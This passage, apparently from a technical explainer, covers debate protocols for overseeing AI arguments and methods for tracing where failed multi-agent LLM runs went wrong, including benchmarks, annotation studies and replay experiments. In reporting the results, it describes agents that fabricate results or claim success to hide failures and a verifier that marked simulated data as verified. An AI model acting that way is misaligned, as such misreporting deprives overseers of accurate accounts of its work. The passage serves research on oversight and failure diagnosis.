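Stability also affects how long training takes. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level down, so that catching a lie late in the debate outweighs all the prover's earlier losses. With d levels, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. For ten levels of five-way splits, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 2 and about 10 million if ρ is 5.

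Without a stable split, the prover loses even if its argument is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, and the honest estimator can still win on average against false arguments. But the protocol then rejects many of the long, delicate and true arguments that made obfuscation a problem. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such parts of an argument in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

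Besides stability, the protocol requires an honest prover that can answer every subquestion that could come up. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥 for a split into q parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about 10³⁶ for the hospital planner's 40, so the protocol has to split questions into a few parts at a time. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs the estimator from the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find it some other way. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by defining stability through the separate error rate of each subclaim instead of conditional probabilities.

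Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both a prover and an estimator with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, using questions about long passages. Training did not reliably improve either side. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed around 60%, and its rewards as a prover were mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims above them, and the estimator rated almost every claim near 50%.

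Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, not merely to insufficient scale. But they tested only small models on shallow trees with noisy rewards, all of which they list as limitations. They also did not test obfuscated arguments. Because the provers could not write sensible subclaims, the experiment is only weak evidence about how the protocol would work with models that can.

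## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

When the ministry receives a wrong list, it knows that the run failed but not which of the 42 nodes to count the failure against. To estimate ε for a node, it needs to know how many times the node received correct inputs and how many of those times it made an error, and it can't get either number from the final list.

In the earlier chain of three nodes, each with an ε of 10%, 271 of 1,000 runs end with a wrong percentage, which node 3 writes. If an engineer attributes every failure to node 3, its failure rate looks like 27.1% and the other two nodes look perfect. Tracing each failure back to where it began gives the true 10% for every node.

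### First error, decisive step and symptom

Suppose one agent compiles the whole list in a single context:

| Step | What happens | Role in the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent opens last year's register, which has 39 hospitals | First error |
| 2 | It notices the date and opens this year's register | Repair |
| 3 | It notes that column A of hospital 17's return covers all emergency patients, when it covers only the seriously ill | Decisive step |
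| 4 | It calculates 96% from column A | Inherited error |
| 5 | It records "met" for hospital 17 | Inherited error |
| 6 | It submits the list | Inherited error |
| 7 | A checking program reports a wrong entry | Visible symptom |

The *first error* is at step 1, but the agent repairs it and the list is unaffected. The *visible symptom* comes at step 7, when it becomes clear that the run has gone wrong. The *decisive step* is the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is step 3, which is also the origin step, the earliest deviation that led to the failure. Correcting step 5 would also have made the run succeed, and an annotator might well choose it because the wrong answer first appears there.

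The origin and the decisive step can differ. If the agent had also misread hospital 31's return, correcting step 3 would leave one wrong entry, and the list would still fail.

The mistakes at steps 1 and 3 both count towards ε, because the agent made them on correct inputs. Counting only the origins of failed runs therefore gives the rate of errors that cause a failure, which can be far lower than ε. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators found 381 local errors in 50 failed runs, although each run had only one labelled critical error.

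The usual formal definition of the decisive step comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected and the later actions adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Read literally, this rule selects step 1 in the table, since a run with no mistakes from step 1 onwards would succeed. To exclude errors that were later repaired, the same agent has to continue the run after the correction, with its usual weaknesses.

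### How well people and models find the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the first large dataset for this problem. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents on practical questions that require web searches and files. Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialists, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team for each question. Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15 to 30% of their first labels.

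The researchers then had GPT-4o find the same agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases. Judging one step at a time was best at identifying the right step, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with 11.6% for random guessing, averaged the same way.

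Newer models do better on these runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that five methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the exact step in 30 to 36% of them. The paper's own benchmark has 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and half of the labelled steps lie at least 48 steps before the end. The best of the five methods found only 13.2% of the labelled steps. A new method, which checks whether an agent introduced an error or received it in its instructions, found 24.1%. In a separate test on 200 runs, removing this check lowered accuracy by three percentage points, which could be chance.

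| Who or what names them | Responsible agent | Exact step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess, Who&When | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Best GPT-4o methods, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Best method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LongRCA Bench | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Agreement between two people, LongRCA Bench | 66.1% | 40.3% |

Stronger models raised the best result a little, with Kimi K3 naming the exact step in 31.5% of the 200-run subset. Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be in the labels, since two people who independently labelled the same run chose steps more than 20 apart in 38% of cases (last row of the table). Clearer guidance or easier runs can reduce such disagreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators who had practised on reference examples all chose the same node 74% of the time.

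Wrong guesses also tend to be too late in the run. *TrajAudit* (2026), which tests a diagnostic tool for coding agents, reports that 81% of wrong guesses fell after the labelled step, by 14.5 steps on average. The tool found 54 to 57% of errors in the middle of a run but only 19 to 26% of those in the first fifth, where the mistake is often in a plan and nothing looks wrong yet.

This bias distorts estimates of node failure rates. Suppose that in the three-node chain, a tracer places half of the errors from nodes 1 and 2 one node too late. The estimated failure rates are then 5%, 10% and 14.7%, so an engineer would start by improving node 3, although the true rate is 10% at every node.

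### Labels for the kind of failure

Some researchers label what kind of failure occurred instead of where it began. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced MAST, a taxonomy with 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. They developed it from 150 runs and released more than 1,600 labelled ones. An engineer can use such labels to see, for example, that a system often stops too early or repeats steps.

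The labels are less useful for choosing a repair. Wang and colleagues assigned the mode "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs and traced their origins. Sixteen of the failures began with an agent's wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a garbled handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A verifier would have needed to check something different for each kind of origin, such as the source of a fact or whether the team was working on the right question.

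### What 95 failed runs contained

That analysis is part of a November 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs from beginning to end, 88 from Who&When and seven from the human-labelled part of the MAST data. For each run, the annotator recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

Claude annotated all the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. It followed a four-page protocol with 38 fields and had to cite a place in the log for every step it named. The researchers revised the protocol after a pilot on 20 runs. They did not measure how well human annotators would agree with Claude. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. The sample was not random, although its Who&When runs were similar in length to those in the full dataset.

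In the Who&When runs, faults usually entered early. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. The largest group of origins (42%) was wrong decisions by agents that had enough information to decide correctly. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a lookup that never took place.

Claude identified the origins without seeing the human labels in Who&When, so the researchers could compare the two. The origin matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of 88 runs, came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and came later in 11. When it was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. When it was later, the agents had usually repaired the labelled error, and a different one caused the failure. The researchers checked the 11 later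 cases by hand but report no such check of the 37 earlier ones, so some of those differences may be Claude's mistakes.

In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave the experts a garbled or substituted version of the task before they started work, so they never received the real question. As with the ministry's planner, the failure counts against the node that wrote the instruction, not the experts.

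In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop recurred in another form.

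The sample makes this result almost inevitable. The researchers selected only failed runs and then recorded a fault that led to the failure. If a response had completely removed that fault, the run would probably have succeeded, or the annotator would have recorded a different fault. So the zero can't be used to estimate the recovery rate in the three-state model. The 72% also doesn't show that unused evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. In the coding-agent runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, visible signs of an error were about equally common in both.

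Claude also judged what might have prevented each failure. Restoring the agent's state to just before the origin would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have followed it again. An independent judge that read the unused evidence would have had a chance to catch the fault in 74% of runs. Nobody reran the systems with these controls, so it is unknown how many failures they would have prevented.

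### Crashes outside the model

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, which stopped the system. The harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A text search of all 184 Who&When logs, which needed no judgement by a model, found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. The harness supplied an answer in 25 of the 26.

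Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures, most often the one that browses the web. Some of these agents may have made real mistakes before the crash. But a program that learns to pick the web agent will score well on such runs even when the content filter caused the final failure.

The crashes also make it unclear what to divide by when calculating a failure rate. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks, of which 42 succeed, 32 fail through the agents' own errors and 26 crash:

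| Treatment of crashes | Failures / runs | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 58 / 100 | 58% |
| Leave them out | 32 / 74 | 43% |
| Keep them in the total but not among the failures | 32 / 100 | 32% |

The 58% is the failure rate users experience, since a crash leaves the task undone whatever caused it. The 43% is a fair estimate of the agents' own failure rate only if crashes are equally likely in runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed. They may not be, because a stuck run makes more requests, which gives the filter more chances to reject one. The 32% is too low an estimate because it treats every crashed run as if the agents would have succeeded.

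To estimate an error rate per step, an engineer can use the part of the run before the crash. Each step completed on correct inputs counts as a trial, and any mistake in it counts as an error. This uses the work the agents finished without counting a crash caused by the filter as their error. It still assumes that crashes are unrelated to how likely the next step was to fail.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by excluding runs. They planned 5,040 runs by coding agents, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of the infrastructure. They then kept only 89 of the 240 tasks so they could compare all their systems on the same work. Of the remaining 1,794 runs, 66% failed. If the other completed runs failed at the same rate, counting the 1,197 missing runs as failures would raise the rate to 74%. Excluding the missing runs was reasonable for a study of how agents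 go wrong, but a buyer would need the rate that includes them.

### Where the two studies agree

In the coding-agent study, the median decisive error came at step 7, which supports the finding that failed runs go wrong early. Its labels were also checked more thoroughly. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, then two people reviewed the full log and settled the final ones. The reviewers agreed well (κ of 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels), but both had seen the same draft, which may have made their judgements more alike.

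Both studies attribute many failures to poor use of available information. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, 58% of decisive errors occurred when the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted something it could have known, while 33% came from a lack of knowledge or ability. For example, one agent got the message "sudo: not found", which meant a program for running commands as an administrator was missing. The agent concluded instead that it lacked permission and built a shared directory in the wrong place.

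In the 95-run study, 26% of failures began with a fabrication. In the study of coding agents, 26% of failed runs contained fabricated success, but 84% of those fabrications began at or after the point where the run was lost. An invented result in a log can be either the cause of a failure or an attempt to hide one, and an annotator has to look at what came before it to tell which.

### Replaying a run from the middle

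A reader who labels a step as the cause of a failure is judging what would have happened if that step had been different. *Counterfactual replay* tests this judgment by restoring the run to an earlier state and letting the agent continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that researchers often define causes this way but then identify them from the log alone. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a model judge assigned failed runs to seven categories, including the accumulation of earlier errors. The judge agreed well with people on a sample of 40 runs, but nobody resumed a run to see whether removing the earlier errors would have helped.

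Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how an agent's chance of success changed during a failed run. They restored the run after a given step and had the same agent continue many times with fresh random choices. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of V(t), the chance of success after step t. The loss at that step is

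drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, V ends at zero, so the drops add up to the chance of success at the start. Suppose an agent completes the list 60% of the time. In one failed run, its chance of success is still 60% after step 2, but falls to 15% after step 3 and to zero by the end. Step 3 accounts for 45 of the 60 points lost, or three-quarters of the failure.

Shen and colleagues measured how the agent's chance of success changed from step to step in 47 failed attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B to fix software bugs. They also had four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, read each log and name the step with the first mistake. At 66% of the steps the models named, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. The models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

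The measurements were useful for deciding when to restart. The researchers estimated that restarting at the best measured point would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. When they ran 240 restarts at the measured points, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

The comparison can understate the labels' accuracy, because replay often can't find the exact step either. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the true largest drop in the chance of success only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for at least half of the loss. Even with 32 continuations from a single point, the estimated chance of success has a standard error of about eight percentage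 points.

Replay also takes a lot of computation. Each failed run needed an average of 331 continuations, including about 55 to test the models' labels. If the average continuation is half as long as a full run, explaining one failure takes as much computation as about 165 new runs. The researchers could also reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others produced output that changed from one execution to the next. A run in which an agent emailed a hospital would be even harder to replay, since nobody can undo the email's effect on the recipient.

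Restarting the agent without correcting it also misses mistakes that the agent always makes. Suppose it always misreads hospital 17's return at step 3. Its chance of success is then zero both before and after that step, so there is no drop, even though correcting the step would save every run. A label on a step with no drop can therefore still be correct. To limit this problem, Shen and colleagues used only tasks on which the agent succeeded in two to six of eight attempts, which left only 21 of their 150 tasks.

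*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests corrections by rerunning the task from the suspected step. A model reads a failed run in a simulated online shop, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement action and, as a control, five times from its own original action, because a second try can succeed by luck. If four of the five corrected runs succeed and one of the five control runs does, the method credits the correction with raising the success rate by 60 percentage points.

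On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own, the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the control did. The differences between the 13 models tested were too small to rank them. Still, repairing half of these failures with one action must require a good understanding of them, even if models seldom match human labels for the exact step.

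However, a repair can succeed at a later step than the one where the error began. In the hospital run, replacing step 5 with "record 'missed' for hospital 17" fixes the list without correcting the error from step 3. Canale and Soulis accept this because they want to measure useful repairs, but an engineer estimating ε still has to find the earlier error.

### Splitting the part that failed

Tracing a failure is much easier when a task tree separates the work into nodes, because the engineer can inspect each node's recorded inputs and output, correct one output, and rerun only the nodes that depend on it. For hospital 17, the engineer would change one lookup's answer and call the combining node once.

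Ought built a workflow around this idea before most of the agent studies. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer starts with a simple split of the task and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through the record of every call to find the subtask that failed. The developer then splits that subtask further, or gives it better context or instructions, and runs the examples again.

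One task was to decide from a medical trial's report whether the trial had used a placebo. The original program chose the most relevant paragraph and then answered from it. In all 14 trials it misclassified, it had missed the paragraph that most clearly mentioned the placebo. The researchers therefore had the model examine every paragraph separately and combine the answers. They also had it identify the groups in each trial and judge whether any had received a placebo, but they found from the records that this second method contributed almost nothing.

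| Task | Original program | After repeated splitting and revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These results come from test examples the researchers set aside, though the placebo descriptions cover only 20 trials. The models are also very old, and a current model could probably read a whole paper at once. Even a short program that searched for words such as "placebo" reached 94% on the first task, but it got only 10% on describing the placebo, so the split was more valuable for the descriptions.

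The third task shows why one round of tracing may not be enough. The original program often reported that a paper did not mention how well participants had followed the treatment when it did. Reppert and colleagues traced all 51 of these errors to the choice of paragraph. But when they supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose only from 53% to 77%, or about 32 fewer errors among the 135 answers. The answering step apparently still failed in many of the other cases, which nobody could have seen while it was receiving the wrong paragraph.
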